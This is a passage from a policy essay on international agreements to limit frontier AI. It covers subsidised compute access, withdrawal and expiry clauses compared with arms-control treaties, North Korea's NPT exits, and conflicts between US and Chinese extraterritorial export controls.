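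Computing time may be easier to offer. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites research that found cloud regions with the chips needed for AI in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Open weights don't solve this problem, because users still have to pay for the hardware. The paper suggests combining monitored cloud services with subsidised access, though it predicts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight will go elsewhere.

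Such offers could become expensive if every country demanded one, including those that had no prospect of training a dangerous model. The parties might give basic access to all members and reserve larger benefits for countries with the chips or engineers to train such a model. That would reward countries for becoming a threat, so the benefits would have to depend on continued inspections and end if a country expanded its capacity without declaring it.

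### Leaving the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how eight arms control and environmental agreements end. None lists conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out what a government must do to leave early. The table compares six of them.

| Agreement | Reason required | Notice | Countries that gave notice |
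|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None | Two years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Extraordinary events | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | Three months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | Twelve months | None |
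| Paris Agreement | None | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |

Where a treaty requires a departing government to cite extraordinary events, that government decides for itself whether they have occurred. A country can also stop complying without leaving. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, although the treaty remained formally in force until it expired.

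Finke recommends that an agreement limiting training computation require four months' notice of withdrawal. He considers a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members should have time to leave and stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, the outsider could catch up while members were still bound. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

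His reasoning applies better to a limit on training than to a ban on releases. If an outsider publishes a dangerous model, members can't regain any lost advantage by publishing their own. The remaining members would mainly want time to negotiate and prepare their defences, which favours a longer notice period, such as the 12 months in the draft superintelligence treaty.

A country under a training limit would also need time to train a model after leaving. If it had to give 120 days' notice before it could start a 100-day training run, the others would have at least 220 days before it had a new model. If the agreement restricted only releases, the country could train the model while still a member and publish it on day 121. The parties could prohibit this by making the restriction permanent for any model that a country trained before it left. The departing government might still release the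 model, but that would breach the agreement, and the others could punish it.

Finke also proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the parties settle on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. He acknowledges that developers might spend the final months preparing for the end. Under a release agreement, they could stockpile unpublished models and release them all when it lapsed, so the permanent restriction would have to cover expiry as well as withdrawal.

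### North Korea's two departures

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, while inspectors were asking about plutonium that it had not declared. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

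Many governments rejected this argument, and Finke notes that the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty. These objections changed little in practice. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

North Korea's 1993 notice that it would leave the NPT gave diplomats time to make a deal, so a notice period can be useful even if it doesn't settle the dispute. When North Korea left in 2003, the other parties had no measures ready to take effect automatically. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT, but did not require it to return technology it had acquired as a member. An AI agreement could write that duty into the contracts under which its members buy chips.

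### When one country's law reaches into another

If a foreign government won't act, a powerful country can apply its own law to companies abroad. The United States does this through the *foreign direct product rule*, which requires an American licence for some goods made in other countries with American technology. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, credits such rules with preventing ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers.

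China has copied the US technique of using export controls to regulate foreign companies. According to Cui (2025), in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the United States extended its restrictions on 29 September 2025 to companies at least half owned by firms on its control lists, and China announced expanded rare-earth controls ten days later. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that China's controls included a similar 50% ownership rule and also covered some foreign goods made with Chinese technology. Both governments suspended these expansions in their trade truce, but neither renounced the power to regulate foreign companies.

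AI companies could easily face contradictory orders. The Straits Times reports that China's draft controls would treat deploying a covered model overseas as a technology export, so a Chinese developer could need Beijing's permission to run its model in an American company's data centre. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. If Washington suspected a breach and demanded the developer's training records, the developer would have to break one country's law or the other's unless Beijing approved the transfer.

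In 1982, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline anyway. The company complied, and the United States cut it off from American exports. After protests from several allies, Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

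Some governments have since passed *blocking statutes*, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Most large European companies still left Iran, because they had more to lose in the American market. China issued its own blocking rules in 2021. These threaten companies more, because many foreign firms also depend on the Chinese market.

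Extraterritorial law can work on a company that needs the American market, but it antagonises governments whose cooperation an AI agreement requires. The United States can't monitor the supply of chips without the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. Each time it overrides an ally's decision, it also gives foreign manufacturers another reason to remove American components from their products, which reduces the reach of its law.

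The parties could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing on who acts first. A developer's home government might have 48 hours to stop a suspected release or open an investigation. After that, the other parties could act against the developer's business in their own territories. Each party would promise not to use its blocking or data laws against measures that followed this procedure. That would protect companies from contradictory orders from the parties, but a country outside the agreement could still order its companies to ignore the parties' demands.
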